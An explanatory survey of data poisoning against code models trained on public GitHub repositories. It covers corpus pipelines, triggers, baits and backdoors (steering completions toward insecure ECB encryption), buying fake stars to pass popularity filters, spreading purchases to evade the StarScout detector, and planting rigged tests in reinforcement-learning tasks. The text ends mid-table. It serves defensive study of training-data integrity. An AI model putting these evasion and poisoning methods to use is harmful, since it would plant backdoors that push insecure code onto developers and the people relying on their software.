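# Data-integrity threats to machine-learning pipelines that scrape public repositories

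## How public repositories become training data

Developers train language models on very large amounts of text and code, much of it copied automatically from public websites. The main source of code is GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their projects. Anyone can open a GitHub account and publish files there, so someone who wants to change how a model behaves can try to do it by publishing files and waiting for a model developer to copy them. Security researchers call this data poisoning, and it is the central threat to the integrity of training data from public repositories.

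A repository is a folder of a project's files, together with a record of changes to them. When the owner makes it public, anyone can read and download it. Visitors with an account can also star it (a public mark of interest, which GitHub counts on the repository's page), make their own copy, called a fork, open an issue to report a problem, or send a pull request to propose a change to the files.

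Model developers want material from public repositories because it records what programmers do in practice. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) attribute the accuracy of code-completion tools to the large number of real decisions by real developers in their training data. Model developers want too much of this material to read it before collecting it, so software selects it by fixed rules. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that GitHub users created 95,075,061 public issues and pull requests between June 1 and September 30, 2026, or about 32,000 an hour.

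### From repository to training corpus

The selected files form a training corpus, the whole collection that developers train a model on. *UltraData-Code* (2026) lists the steps that existing code corpora combine: identifying the programming language, screening licences and other metadata, removing generated or sensitive content, and removing near-duplicates. The Stack v2 is the best example of these steps to follow because its makers published the rules along with the data. In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) describe how they built the corpus and trained the StarCoder2 models on it. Further figures come from *the-stack-v2*, the dataset's official page, maintained by BigCode, the open research collaboration behind the corpus.

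A developer first needs a list of the repositories that exist. For The Stack v2, Lozhkov's team took its list from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that periodically crawls code-hosting sites, as it stood on September 6, 2023. The Stack v3 combined Software Heritage's list with every repository that appears in GH Archive, a public log of GitHub activity, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a news article on the release. GH Archive has since become less complete. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* reports that in August 2026 it held roughly 2% of the issue volume that a direct crawl recorded. That figure covers issues, not new repositories, but a developer who now relies on GH Archive to find repositories, or to count their stars as Lozhkov's team did, should expect gaps.

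Lozhkov and colleagues then selected the code, keeping only the latest version of each repository's main branch, the line of development that visitors see by default. Their published rules set no minimum number of stars, although other developers do set one; *daVinci-LLM* (2026), for example, has a threshold of 10. The main test was the licence. GH Archive had no licence on record for 96.93% of the repositories, so the team ran a licence detector over their files. They then excluded code under commercial licences or under copyleft licences, which require anyone who redistributes the code to keep it open. Code with a permissive licence or no licence stayed in, so an uploader completely controls whether code passes this test.

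BigCode downloaded 3.28 billion unique files, totaling 67.5 terabytes, from 104.2 million repositories. It skipped binary files, empty files and files larger than 10 megabytes. BigCode distributes a list of identifiers rather than the files themselves, so developers who want to train on the corpus have to fetch the contents from Software Heritage's storage.

Much of what people publish on GitHub is copied from somewhere else on GitHub, and repeated files waste computation, so the next step removes duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find. For near-copies, software breaks each file into overlapping runs of five tokens (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) and measures how far two files' sets of runs, $A$ and $B$, overlap:

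$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The Jaccard similarity of two files, $J$, is the number of short runs of text they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two files combined. It is 1 for identical sets of runs and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Computing it for every pair among billions of files is impractical, so MinHash estimates it by putting all possible runs in a random order and noting which of a file's own runs comes first. The chance that two files have the same first run equals $J$, so repeating this with many random orders gives an estimate. Hugging Face's data card for *The Stack v3* lists 256 orders, enough to estimate a similarity of 0.7 to within about three percentage points. A second method puts files with similar lists of first runs into the same bucket, so that software compares only likely matches.

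The Stack v2 and The Stack v3 both use a threshold of 0.7 for near-duplicates and keep one file from each group. For v2, Lozhkov and colleagues favoured the file from the repository with more stars and forks, and broke ties by latest commit date. For v3, the order is stars, forks, a permissive licence, then earliest creation date. Near-duplicate removal reduced v2 to 32.1 terabytes. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that the developers, while building v3, found a bug that had made the earlier pipeline discard more files than they intended.

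Filtering then removes files that look useless for training. For most languages, the team dropped files with very long lines, more than 100,000 lines, fewer than a quarter of their characters as letters, large blocks of encoded data, or a notice in the first five lines that they were generated automatically. Fifteen volunteers also looked at samples to judge about 1,000 file extensions, rather than to vet individual files, and excluded 130 of the extensions. Other software masked names, passwords and email addresses, and removed files containing the answers to benchmark tests. A virus scanner removed 59,442 files, 0.009% of the 654 million it checked. The team removed another 22,066 at the request of 91 users and organisations.

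These filters removed a far larger share of files in some languages than in others. Of the 90.23 million HTML files left after near-duplicate removal, 5.23 million reached the training set of the largest model. The number of Python files fell by only about 1.3%, from 56.93 million to 56.19 million, so an ordinary-looking Python file that reached the filters was almost certain to pass them.

| Stage | Size of The Stack v2 |
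|---|---|
| After discovery, selection and download | 104.2 million repositories, 3.28 billion unique files, 67.5 TB |
| After removal of near-duplicates | 32.1 TB |
| After filtering (code only) | about 775 billion tokens |
| With issues, pull requests, documentation and other text added | about 913 billion tokens |

Training is the last stage. The software feeds the model stretches of the corpus and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token better. StarCoder2-15B, the largest model of the family, trained on 4.1 trillion tokens, or about four and a half passes over its data. A file that remained after the earlier stages therefore influenced the weights several times. The team grouped the corpus by repository, so the model processed the file alongside others from the same repository.

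A file from a public repository can be used to train more than one model. *Common Corpus* (2025) took its code from The Stack v1 and v2, and the recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) starts from repositories that NVIDIA had already gathered for its Nemotron 3 models. BigCode removes code from The Stack v2 on request and asks users to move to the newest version, but a later removal does not change a model that has already been trained. StarCoder2, for example, was trained on version 2.0.1, before version 2.1.0 dropped more repositories.

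### Triggers, baits and backdoors

Suppose a programmer is writing code to encrypt a file with AES, a standard cipher, and has to name a mode of operation. Her code-completion tool normally suggests CBC, a reasonable choice. An attacker wants it to suggest ECB, an outdated mode that encrypts each block of the file separately. Identical blocks then produce identical encrypted blocks, so anyone who intercepts the encrypted file can see where the original repeats.

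The attacker publishes files in which that same call ends in ECB. Each is a poisoned file, one that an attacker has written or altered so that a model learns something from it. The unfinished encryption call is the trigger, the context in which the attacker wants to steer the model, and ECB is the bait, the output he wants. If the attack succeeds, training on the files gives the model a backdoor, a learned link between trigger and bait. The backdoor leaves the model's other behaviour nearly unchanged, so an ordinary accuracy test would show little. Schuster and colleagues carried out this attack on completion models in the laboratory. *TROJANPUZZLE* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) extends it to longer pieces of code and calls the bait the "payload".

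Data poisoning in the strict sense means changing a model's behaviour by planting or altering files in its training corpus. Model poisoning does this by altering the weights directly, for instance by training a finished model a little further on poisoned files and republishing it. The attacker needs access to the model somewhere between its maker and its user. Schuster and colleagues name two possible access points, the editor plugin that contains the model and the server that trains it. They also point out that tampering there might go unnoticed because programmers review code changes line by line but seldom keep a comparable history of a model's weights. Data poisoning requires much less access, since anyone who owns a repository that developers train on can try it.

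Unlike ordinary malware, which harms the person who runs it, a poisoned file in either attack works without being run. The harm appears later, in a program that somebody else wrote with the model's help. *You Autocomplete Me* kept its poisoned files syntactically correct, because a broken file would be easy to spot, but let them malfunction, because nothing in training would execute them. A virus scan like the one on The Stack v2 compares files with signatures of known malicious software, so it is unlikely to flag a short, valid program that uses a weak encryption mode.

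### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker in this literature is an outsider who can open accounts, publish repositories, edit his own files and give stars. He can also download other people's public code and search it for the contexts in which programmers make security decisions. He has no access to the training run and does not need to know the model's architecture. He also cannot alter what the victim types, so the trigger has to be something programmers already write, rather than a secret password they would never type.

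From this position he needs to succeed twice:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{collected}) \times P(\text{model changes} \mid \text{collected})$$

A poisoned file must get through discovery, selection, downloading, removal of duplicates and filtering to reach the training set. Its effect on the model then depends on how many other poisoned files got through, how often the model trains on them and how much clean code counteracts them. Even if the attack succeeds at both steps, it only produces a bad suggestion, which the user must still accept. Aghakhani and colleagues assume that the victim accepts the tool's suggestions with little checking, and cite earlier work in which participants with access to a code-suggestion model wrote more vulnerabilities than those without.

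Removal of near-duplicates may be a bigger obstacle to poisoning than it looks. Both of these experiments made poisoned files by a convenient method, changing or inserting a line in real files from popular repositories. If a 15-token line is inserted into a 1,000-token file in which no five-token sequence repeats, the old and new versions share 992 of 1,015 sequences, a similarity of 0.98. Under the rules of The Stack v2, the two would probably land in the same group, and only the copy from the repository with more stars would stay. To avoid this, the attacker would have to insert more than 417 new tokens to fall below the similarity threshold, rewrite the file more thoroughly, or own the more popular repository. Stars can therefore affect which files stay in a corpus even if it has no popularity filter. These calculations are based on the published rules, and neither team ran its poisoned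 files through that pipeline.

An open corpus also gives an attacker some help, because he can run the published filters on his files before uploading them. The Stack has a public tool, "Am I in The Stack?", that lets programmers find their own code and ask for its removal, and an attacker could use it to check whether his repository was included. He may not need a repository that developers notice, because the StarCoder2 training data also included about 11 billion tokens of GitHub issues, which users can post on other people's projects. Lozhkov and colleagues kept issue threads with at least two participants, a condition an attacker could easily meet by opening two accounts, as well as shorter threads with a single author. The Stack v3 excludes issues and pull requests.

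### Closed commercial models

Developers of closed models, which customers can use but not download, have published little about their training data. Lozhkov and colleagues wrote in February 2024 that OpenAI and Google gave paid access to GPT-4 and Gemini without disclosing how they had developed them, and that the makers of Code Llama, Mistral and DeepSeekCoder had released weights but not training data. Companies have published more since then. ByteDance's *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a pipeline that starts with a raw GitHub crawl, removes exact and near-duplicates, and then filters for quality with language models. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* describes NVIDIA's code corpus for Nemotron 3 as a deduplicated collection of public repositories with permissive licences. But anyone can download these models' weights, and their documentation does not show how closed models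 are trained.

Closed developers probably train on public code and process it in similar ways, since they face the same duplicates, licences and junk. As of 2026, outsiders cannot look up which repositories these developers copy, whether they require a minimum number of stars, which of two near-identical files they keep, what they scan for, or how many passes they make over the data. Attackers targeting a closed model have to guess these details, as do researchers who want to know whether an attack on an open pipeline would also work on a closed one.

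## Selecting repositories by popularity

Many of the developers who publish their selection rules choose repositories by popularity. A popularity filter admits a repository to a corpus only if its count of stars, forks or downloads is above some threshold. Applying the filter is far faster than judging the code itself, because GitHub publishes star and fork counts and a developer can read them before downloading any files.

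Three out of four developers also consider the star count before they use or contribute to a project, according to *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018). They star projects to show appreciation, to bookmark them or because they use them, none of which requires reading the code. Star counts correlated moderately with the number of contributors and forks, weakly with the number of commits (recorded changes to the files) and not at all with a repository's age. Earlier studies cited by He, Kapravelos and colleagues in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (2024) found that stars do not correlate highly with downloads or installations.

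Dataset builders have accepted the approximation because they had no obvious alternative. *Public Git Archive* (2018), a dataset of top-starred repositories, treats a project's star count as a proxy for public awareness and quality. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) also used stars as a proxy for quality in *The Pile*, a large text collection for training language models. They followed the example of WebText, an earlier corpus of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Apart from size limits, stars were their only quality test for code, and they left further filtering to future work.

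### The rules in documented corpora

The minimum number of stars varies widely. Xu, Alon and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*, required 50 stars for the training data of PolyCoder, a model trained on 12 programming languages. *On the Nature of Code Cloning in Open-Source Java Projects* (2021) gives the same minimum for Public Git Archive. *CCT5* (2023), which describes a model of code changes, uses repositories with more than 500 stars, a cut-off already common in GitHub research.

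Other developers rank repositories instead of setting a minimum. *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (2022) sorts projects by stars, then drops those with fewer than 1,500 pull requests. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), which covers training data for coding agents (models that edit files and run commands on their own), takes pull requests from the 10,000 most-starred repositories.

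| Corpus | Collected or published | Popularity rule | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Public Git Archive* | early 2018 | at least 50 stars | 182,014 repositories |
| *The Pile*, GitHub part | 2021 | more than 100 stars | 95 GiB, sampled from 631 GiB |
| PolyCoder (Xu and colleagues) | October 2021 | at least 50 stars, up to about 25,000 repositories per language | 147,095 repositories |
| *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* | 2022 | ranking by stars, then at least 1,500 pull requests | pull requests in nine languages |
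| *CCT5* | October 2022 | more than 500 stars | commits in six languages |
| The Stack v2 | September 2023 | none | 104.2 million repositories |
| *Seed-Coder*, commits | 2025 | at least 100 stars and 10 forks | 74 million commits from 140,000 repositories |
| *daVinci-Dev*, general part | January 2026 | the 10,000 most-starred repositories | 4 million pull requests |
| *daVinci-LLM*, own crawl | March 2026 | at least 10 stars | code files |

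A repository may need more stars than the published minimum to enter a corpus. Xu and colleagues set a minimum of 50 stars, but they took the most popular repositories first and stopped at about 25,000 per language. Python and JavaScript both reached that cap, so 50 stars may not have been enough in those languages. The corpus has only 1,497 Scala repositories, far below the cap, so 50 stars would have been enough in Scala.

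A filter may also cover only part of the training data. The 10-star minimum in *daVinci-LLM* applies to code that the developers crawled themselves. They also used an existing NVIDIA dataset of GitHub code, which they describe as filtered by licence and deduplicated, so a repository with no stars could have entered through it. In *daVinci-Dev*, the 10,000 most-starred repositories supply 26.7 billion tokens. A second, Python-only part supplies 41.9 billion tokens from about 740,000 repositories, of which at least 730,000 must lie outside the top 10,000.

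### The Sybil argument

In a Sybil attack, one party uses many accounts to manipulate a count or a vote. In 2020, Schuster and colleagues argued that an attacker could use one to get past a popularity filter. Developers of code-completion models typically used stars to select popular repositories, and any GitHub user can star any repository. About 600 stars were then enough to put a repository among the top 5,000 for Python, so an attacker who controlled 600 accounts, or paid someone who did, could get a repository into that group. Forks, followers and watchers (users who subscribe to a repository's updates) are just as easy to inflate, and several websites already claimed to sell all of them.

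*Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (Li et al., 2022) describes a scenario in which a developer crawls repositories with, for example, more than 600 stars, and an attacker inflates the star count of a poisoned repository until it looks popular. The paper also describes an attack that does not depend on stars, in which the attacker publishes a new benchmark containing poisoned examples, or a poisoned copy of an existing benchmark, and waits for developers to download it.

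None of these studies demonstrated the whole chain from bought stars to a changed model. Schuster and colleagues added poisoned files to a training corpus, and Li and colleagues mixed poisoned samples into their training data at a rate of 2%, so both sets of experiments begin after the repository has passed the popularity filter. He and colleagues studied how common fake stars are, which repositories they promote and whether they attract real users. The step in between, in which a developer collects a repository because of its fake stars, is an inference.

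Fake stars could plausibly help a malicious repository enter a training corpus that is selected by star count. Hao He and colleagues flagged 18,617 repositories with suspected fake-star campaigns, each with at least 50 suspected fake stars. While those stars remained, every flagged repository would have met a 50-star minimum. However, many were short-lived malware repositories, and a crawler can collect only what is online when it runs. An attacker who wants to poison a corpus must keep the repository and its stars in place until the crawl, probably without knowing when it will happen.

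Developers could make popularity harder to fake by also checking how a project gained its stars. *What's in a GitHub Star?* recommends checking whether they came in a short burst or mostly through promotion on social media. The rules for The Pile and PolyCoder used only the total number of stars. But no check on stars would stop an attacker from adding poisoned files to a genuinely popular repository that they already own or take over.

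### What a place costs

The price of passing a star filter depends on three numbers:

$$\text{cost}=\frac{n\,p}{r}$$

Here $n$ is the number of stars required, $p$ is the price of one star, and $r$ is the share of bought stars still in place when the developer reads the count. The appendix to He and colleagues' study lists sellers found through a Google search in July 2024. The cheapest charged $0.10 a star, with a minimum order of 100 and delivery promised within a week. At that price, 600 stars cost $60 if GitHub removes none of them. If GitHub removes half before the developer reads the count, the attacker must buy 1,200 for $120. At $2.00 a star, the highest price that He and colleagues report, 600 stars would cost $1,200 if none were removed.

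The $60 figure is a rough estimate that combines a star count from 2020 with a price from 2024. The price is what a seller advertised, which may differ from what a buyer would get. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, most people who wanted to attack a commercial coding tool could afford it.

Most of the minimums in the table are below 600 stars and cost less to meet. Fifty stars cost $6.00 at the lowest price for an order of that size, and 100 stars cost $10.00. The smallest order on the list, 20 stars for $2.40, provides twice as many stars as *daVinci-LLM* requires. The commit rule in *Seed-Coder* is harder to meet because it requires 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance activity as well as 100 stars and 10 forks. The owner can make the commits for free but cannot shorten the 100 days, so the wait is probably a bigger nuisance than the price of the stars. Where developers rank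 repositories instead of setting a minimum, the attacker has to look up the star count of the lowest-ranked repository that still qualifies, which changes as other projects gain stars.

An attacker who buys stars pays per repository, regardless of how many files it contains. PolyCoder's corpus contained 24.1 million files from 147,095 repositories, an average of about 164 files each. Buying 50 stars for a repository of that size would cost $6, or less than four cents per file. Spreading the same files over 100 repositories with 50 bought stars each would cost $600.

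The Stack v2 did not filter repositories by popularity, so anyone with a free GitHub account could have published one that qualified, provided that its licence and files passed the other tests. OpenAI also seems to have included unpopular code when training Codex, the model behind the first version of the GitHub Copilot coding assistant. According to Xu and colleagues, that code came from more than 54 million public repositories as of May 2020. *Public Git Archive* had found only 182,014 top-starred repositories two years earlier, so nearly all of the 54 million must have had few stars or none.

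A popularity filter makes it harder to get a poisoned repository into a dataset but does not prevent it. The filter excludes people who upload poisoned files on a whim. More determined attackers have to collect stars, which leaves a public record that defenders can examine, since GitHub shows which accounts starred a repository and when.

### Does filtering by stars improve the model?

Even if a popularity filter is only a weak obstacle to attackers, it might be worth using if it also improved the training data. Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *SantaCoder*, part of the BigCode project, by training models with 1.1 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on Python, Java and JavaScript files from an early version of The Stack. They trained one model on the full dataset, after removing near-duplicates and doing other basic cleaning, and another only on files from repositories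 with at least five stars. More than 40% of the files came from repositories with no stars.

| Language | Full dataset | At least 5 stars | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 75.6 GB | 26.6 GB | 65% |
| Java | 110 GB | 35.8 GB | 67% |
| JavaScript | 82.7 GB | 20.8 GB | 75% |

The researchers then gave each model short programming problems and ran hidden tests on its answers. Their main measure, pass@100, estimates how often at least one of 100 attempts at a problem is correct. The star filter lowered it by 3–6% in all three languages. They also removed single lines from working programs and asked the models to fill them in. The filter lowered the share of lines reproduced exactly from 0.64 to 0.54 in Java, from 0.61 to 0.57 in JavaScript and from 0.42 to 0.37 in Python.

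The filtered model had less than a third as much data to learn from, which could explain its worse performance. Ben Allal and colleagues point out that it fell behind early in training, which suggests that the starred code was also of lower quality for this purpose. Their argument is reasonable, because a smaller dataset should do most of its damage later, once the model has seen the same files many times. However, the experiment did not include a third model trained on a random sample of the same size, which would have shown whether the amount of data alone explained the gap. The experiment also measured only whether short functions worked, so popular repositories could still contain more secure code than unpopular ones.

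The filter has another consequence for poisoning, which the experiment was not designed to test. It shrank the dataset from about 268 GB to 83 GB, so each remaining file made up about 3.2 times as large a share. Because both models trained on the same number of tokens, the filtered one also trained on each file about 3.2 times as often. The same would have been true of files in a poisoned repository that passed the filter with five bought stars. A popularity filter reduces the number of poisoned files in the dataset, but it also removes much of the clean code that would dilute the ones that remain.

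Ben Allal and colleagues left the star filter out of their final model but kept stricter removal of near-duplicates and a filter on the proportion of comments. Other developers still use a minimum number of stars. The rules in *Seed-Coder* and *daVinci-Dev* apply to commits and pull requests, which SantaCoder did not test. A project with many users may well have more careful reviews. The 10-star minimum in *daVinci-LLM* is harder to reconcile with SantaCoder's result because it applies to ordinary code files. On SantaCoder's data, raising the minimum from five stars to ten would have removed another 5%.

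### Scores based on content

The main alternative to counting stars is to examine the files, which some developers do with fixed rules. SantaCoder's comment filter removed files in which comments made up less than 1% or more than 80% of the text. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* measures how closely the files in a repository depend on each other, and keeps the repository if at least 20% of its code files import another. An attacker can easily meet both rules by adding a few comments and making ten files in a 50-file repository import another.

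A learned quality score replaces the fixed rule with a model that gives each document a number. ByteDance used one to filter the code files in Seed-Coder. *The Pile* describes a simpler version for web pages. Gao and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to tell a collection of good pages from ordinary pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. The classifier used single words and pairs of neighbouring words. They then selected pages with a partly random cut-off that favoured high scores and kept about 24% of the pages.

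Gao and colleagues' classifier also shows that a learned score can depend indirectly on popularity. Its good examples came from links posted on Reddit, excluding those with a combined score below 3. Reddit users' votes therefore determined what the classifier learned to treat as good, and it applied that standard to pages nobody had voted on. An attacker could try to change the standard by buying votes for his own pages, but he would need a great many votes because the good examples included 17.1 million documents.

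It would be easier to write files that score well. Suppose an attacker changes one word in a good 1,000-word file, so that an encryption call uses the insecure ECB mode instead of CBC. For a classifier like the one for The Pile, this would change one word out of 1,000 and at most two of the 999 pairs of adjacent words, so the score would hardly move. The poisoned files that Schuster and colleagues made from popular repositories would probably also keep most of the originals' quality. A language model that can analyse code might flag ECB as a bad choice, particularly if its instructions mention security, but it might also give the file a high mark for being clear, well organised and well commented.

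To raise a repository's star count, an attacker has to involve other accounts, which costs money and leaves traces, whereas he can raise its quality score just by editing his own files. If the developer publishes the scoring model, the attacker can test each version on his own computer and upload only the ones that pass. If the model is private, the attacker has to guess, but he can still imitate files that are known to be in similar corpora. This comparison is inferred from how the scores work, not from an attack on one.

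### Repositories as executable tasks

Developers also use repositories to create tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at a task and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. A typical coding task begins with a pull request that fixed a bug. The developer restores the repository to its state before the fix, installs the software it needs and asks the model to repair the bug. The model receives a reward if its repair passes the repository's own tests. SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, consists of tasks like this. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* excludes SWE-bench's repositories and their copies from the training data so that a model does not see the answers in advance.

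Building such tasks requires projects with many pull requests and working tests, and popularity is a convenient way to look for them. For example, *daVinci-Dev* takes some of its pull requests from a ranking of repositories by stars. An attacker could therefore buy stars to get a repository into a set of tasks, just as they could with an ordinary corpus.

An attacker whose pull request becomes an executable task might have more influence than he would through an ordinary file, although this is an inference and not an experimental finding. A poisoned file in a training corpus is one example among many, and clean examples of the same call counteract it. In an executable task, the attacker writes the tests that determine the reward. Suppose his pull request fixes an encryption function, and his test compares the function's output with a stored result produced in ECB mode. A model would then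 receive the full reward for using ECB and none for using a safer mode, because the output wouldn't match. Checking that the tests fail before the attacker's fix and pass after it would not reveal the problem, because his fix also uses ECB.

Executable tasks also pose a risk that ordinary poisoned files do not, because the developer has to run the repository's code, including its installation scripts. A malicious repository could therefore attack the computer on which training takes place. Running each task in an isolated environment limits that damage but does not change the reward the model receives for the task.

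Each task needs a working installation and usable tests, so a set of tasks contains far fewer repositories than a corpus like The Stack v2 (thousands instead of 104 million). This makes it practical for a developer to have a person or a language model read the tests before training begins.

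## Fake stars: how they are sold, measured and detected

A fake star is one that a repository's owner obtained by paying, trading or offering a reward, so it reflects no real interest in the code. Fake stars look the same as real ones on the repository's page, so detecting them requires checking which accounts gave the stars and when.

### How people get fake stars

The easiest way to get fake stars is to buy them. He et al. describe merchants who sell stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100, through their own websites, messaging apps and the Chinese shopping site Taobao. Of the seven sellers on the paper's 2024 price list, four promised delivery instantly or within hours, for $0.12 to $0.67 a star. The slowest took 7 to 30 days and charged $1.62 a star. Fast delivery makes the stars easier to detect because the seller has to use many accounts on one repository in a short time.

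In a 2026 post on Peerlist, a networking site for developers, Saxena counted 24 offers on the freelance marketplace Fiverr, starting at $5 for a basic package of stars and forks. Followdeh, a merchant that also appears on the 2024 list, advertises a 30-day replacement guarantee, and others sell "non-drop" stars that supposedly survive GitHub's clean-ups. These are sellers' claims, but such a guarantee would suit an attacker who needs the stars to last only until a crawler reads the count.

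Other owners trade stars through an exchange site such as GitStar, or a chat group, where members star each other's repositories. Saxena names two more exchanges, GithubStarMate and SafeStarExchange, that run on credits and charge nothing. Owners can also offer gifts to people who star a project. The makers of the database OceanBase did this in 2021, and their chief technology officer later apologised. Stars from gifts are probably the hardest to recognise, since they can come from real people with ordinary accounts. GitHub's rules forbid all of these practices.

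Many buyers of fake stars have no interest in training data. He et al. cite reports of startups buying stars to impress investors, programmers to make their CVs look better, and criminals to get people to download malware.

### The Stargazers Ghost Network

*Stargazers Ghost Network* (Terefos, 2024) describes one of these criminal operations. Its operator, whom the security company Check Point calls Stargazer Goblin, uses more than 3,000 GitHub accounts to spread malware for paying customers. The accounts star, fork and watch malicious repositories to make them look like real projects. Check Point found more than 2,200 such repositories in a short period of monitoring.

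The operator uses different accounts for different tasks. One owns the repository, which has a description and a download link. Another edits the link, and a third stores the malware in a password-protected archive that scanners can't open. The rest star the repository. When GitHub bans the account that stores the malware, the operator puts a new copy elsewhere and changes the link. One repository's link changed six times in two weeks. The accounts that starred such repositories usually remained on GitHub.

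In a campaign around January 2024, more than 380 accounts starred about 30 repositories, and the malware infected more than 1,300 people in under four days. Terefos estimates that the operator earned about $100,000 over the life of the network. Some of the accounts seem to have been stolen from real users, so an account's age is not a reliable sign that its stars are real.

### How StarScout works

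Hao He and colleagues built StarScout, a detector for fake stars across all of GitHub. It reads GH Archive, which held records of 326 million stars, 331 million repositories and 63.9 million users as of January 2025. StarScout looks for two patterns of behaviour, without examining any code, then discards repositories that probably received fake stars without asking for them.

Some sellers register an account, star a customer's repository and never use the account again. StarScout's low-activity check looks for accounts that have starred exactly one repository and done at most one other thing, such as forking it, in the same repository on the same day. A newcomer who stars a friend's project and then loses interest fits the same pattern, so StarScout ignores these stars unless a repository has at least 50 of them. The researchers chose 50 because merchants often set it as their smallest order.

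**Lockstep.** Other sellers reuse their accounts for one customer after another. StarScout looks for a group of accounts, $U$, that have repeatedly starred the same group of repositories, $R$, at around the same times. If $\tau(u,r)$ is the time when account $u$ starred repository $r$, the condition is

$$|U|\ge n,\qquad |R|\ge m,$$

and, for every repository $r$ in $R$, there is a subset of accounts $U_r\subseteq U$ and a starting time $t_r$ such that

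$$|U_r|\ge \rho n \quad\text{and}\quad \tau(u,r)\in[t_r,\;t_r+\Delta t]\ \text{ for every } u\in U_r.$$

He et al. set $n=50$, $m=10$, $\rho=0.5$ and $\Delta t=30$ days. So a group needs at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories, and each repository must have received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within a 30-day period. The period and the 25 accounts can differ between repositories. This allows for a seller who serves customers in different months and doesn't use every account on every order.

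Suppose a seller has exactly 50 accounts and ten customers. To match the pattern, the accounts must give those customers at least 250 stars, an average of five per account. Unconnected users would rarely overlap so much. However, the formula sets only minimum sizes, so 250 different people who each starred one of ten unrelated repositories, 25 per repository, would also satisfy it. A match is suspicious only if the same accounts repeatedly star the same repositories, which is how the researchers describe the pattern in words.

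Checking every possible group would take far too long, so StarScout uses CopyCatch, an algorithm that Facebook deployed to find fake Likes. CopyCatch starts from a few repositories and repeatedly adjusts the time window and the group to make the group as large as possible, though it can miss some groups. StarScout runs it on overlapping six-month stretches of data so that it doesn't miss a campaign that falls across a boundary.

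A seller could try to avoid both patterns by using more accounts. If a seller had 2,000 accounts and picked 50 at random for each order, two orders would share only one or two accounts on average. The accounts would also need other activity, or those used only once would match the low-activity pattern. He et al. argue that sellers can't easily escape detection, because they must either use throwaway accounts or reuse accounts quickly enough to deliver on time. But they also cite research on Facebook in which sellers of fake Likes evaded similar detectors by imitating ordinary users.

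**Postprocessing.** Fake accounts also star famous projects, which the researchers think is camouflage. To avoid blaming the owners, StarScout keeps a repository only if the suspected fake stars made a noticeable difference to it. If $f_k$ is the number of suspected fake stars it gained in month $k$, and $s_k$ is the number of all stars it gained that month, both of these must hold:

$$f_k>50 \ \text{ and }\ \frac{f_k}{s_k}>0.5\ \text{ for at least one month } k,$$

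$$\frac{\sum_k f_k}{\sum_k s_k}>0.1.$$

StarScout classifies a repository that meets both conditions as having had a fake star campaign, and it links the accounts that gave suspected fake stars during the spike months to that campaign.

### The rule applied to an invented repository

Suppose a repository has 40 real stars, 5 of them from May, and its owner buys 600 more that all arrive that month. If StarScout recognises every bought star, the fake share is 600 out of 605 for May and 600 out of 640 overall, so it flags the repository. It would still do so if it recognised only 456 of the bought stars, or 76%, because the shares would be 75% and 71%.

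The same purchase can escape detection if the owner spreads it over a year. If he buys 50 stars a month, no month has more than 50 fake stars, so StarScout never flags the repository, even though 94% of its stars are fake. At $6 an order, the 12 orders would cost $72.

| Real stars | Bought stars | Delivery | Fake share in busiest month | Fake share overall | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 600 | all in one month | 99% | 94% | yes |
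| 40 | 600 | 50 a month for 12 months | about 94% | 94% | no |
| 40 | 50 | all in one month | 91% | 56% | no |
| 10,000 | 600 | all in one month, with 200 real stars | 75% | 5.7% | no |

The third row is the most worrying for a corpus with a low star threshold. PolyCoder's developers required 50 stars, so an attacker could have bought just enough to qualify without triggering the rule. The 10-star minimum in *daVinci-LLM* is even further below the rule's cutoff.

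### What StarScout found

Between July 2019 and December 2024, StarScout found 6.0 million suspected fake stars in 26,254 repositories. The lockstep pattern accounted for 4.93 million and low activity for 1.06 million. After postprocessing, 18,617 repositories, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars remained. That averages about 205 stars per repository, which would cost about $20 at the lowest price on the merchant list.

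These 3.81 million stars are only about 1.2% of all the stars users gave in the period. But fake stars are concentrated in a small number of repositories, so their effect on lists of popular projects is out of proportion to their number. Campaigns became more common from 2022 and surged in 2024. In July 2024, 3,499 repositories had fake star campaigns, which was 16.66% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month.

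News reports often cite 4.5 million fake stars, a figure from an earlier version of the paper, *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024). He et al. first ran StarScout in July 2024 and later added data up to December, which probably explains much of the increase to 6.0 million. Computing's *Fake GitHub stars are being used to inflate malicious repositories* gives 3.1 million, which is also not a separate measurement and may be the earlier version's count after postprocessing.

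### How accurate is it?

He et al. tested StarScout on 847 repositories from the Stargazers Ghost Network, which had received stars from 15,672 suspicious accounts. It found 688 (81%) of the repositories and 11,903 (76%) of the accounts. All 847 repositories had more than 50 stars, so the test doesn't show how well StarScout finds smaller purchases. A criminal network that uses hundreds of accounts on dozens of repositories may also be easier to find than an owner who makes one careful purchase.

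The researchers found it harder to measure precision, the share of flagged repositories that really had fake stars. They chose not to test StarScout on stars they had bought themselves because they didn't want to give money to the sellers. Instead, in January 2025, they checked how many of the flagged repositories and accounts GitHub no longer showed. For comparison, they used 10,000 random repositories with at least 50 stars and 10,000 accounts that had starred such repositories.

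| | Deleted, before postprocessing | Deleted, after postprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories flagged for low activity | 14.38% | 79.36% |
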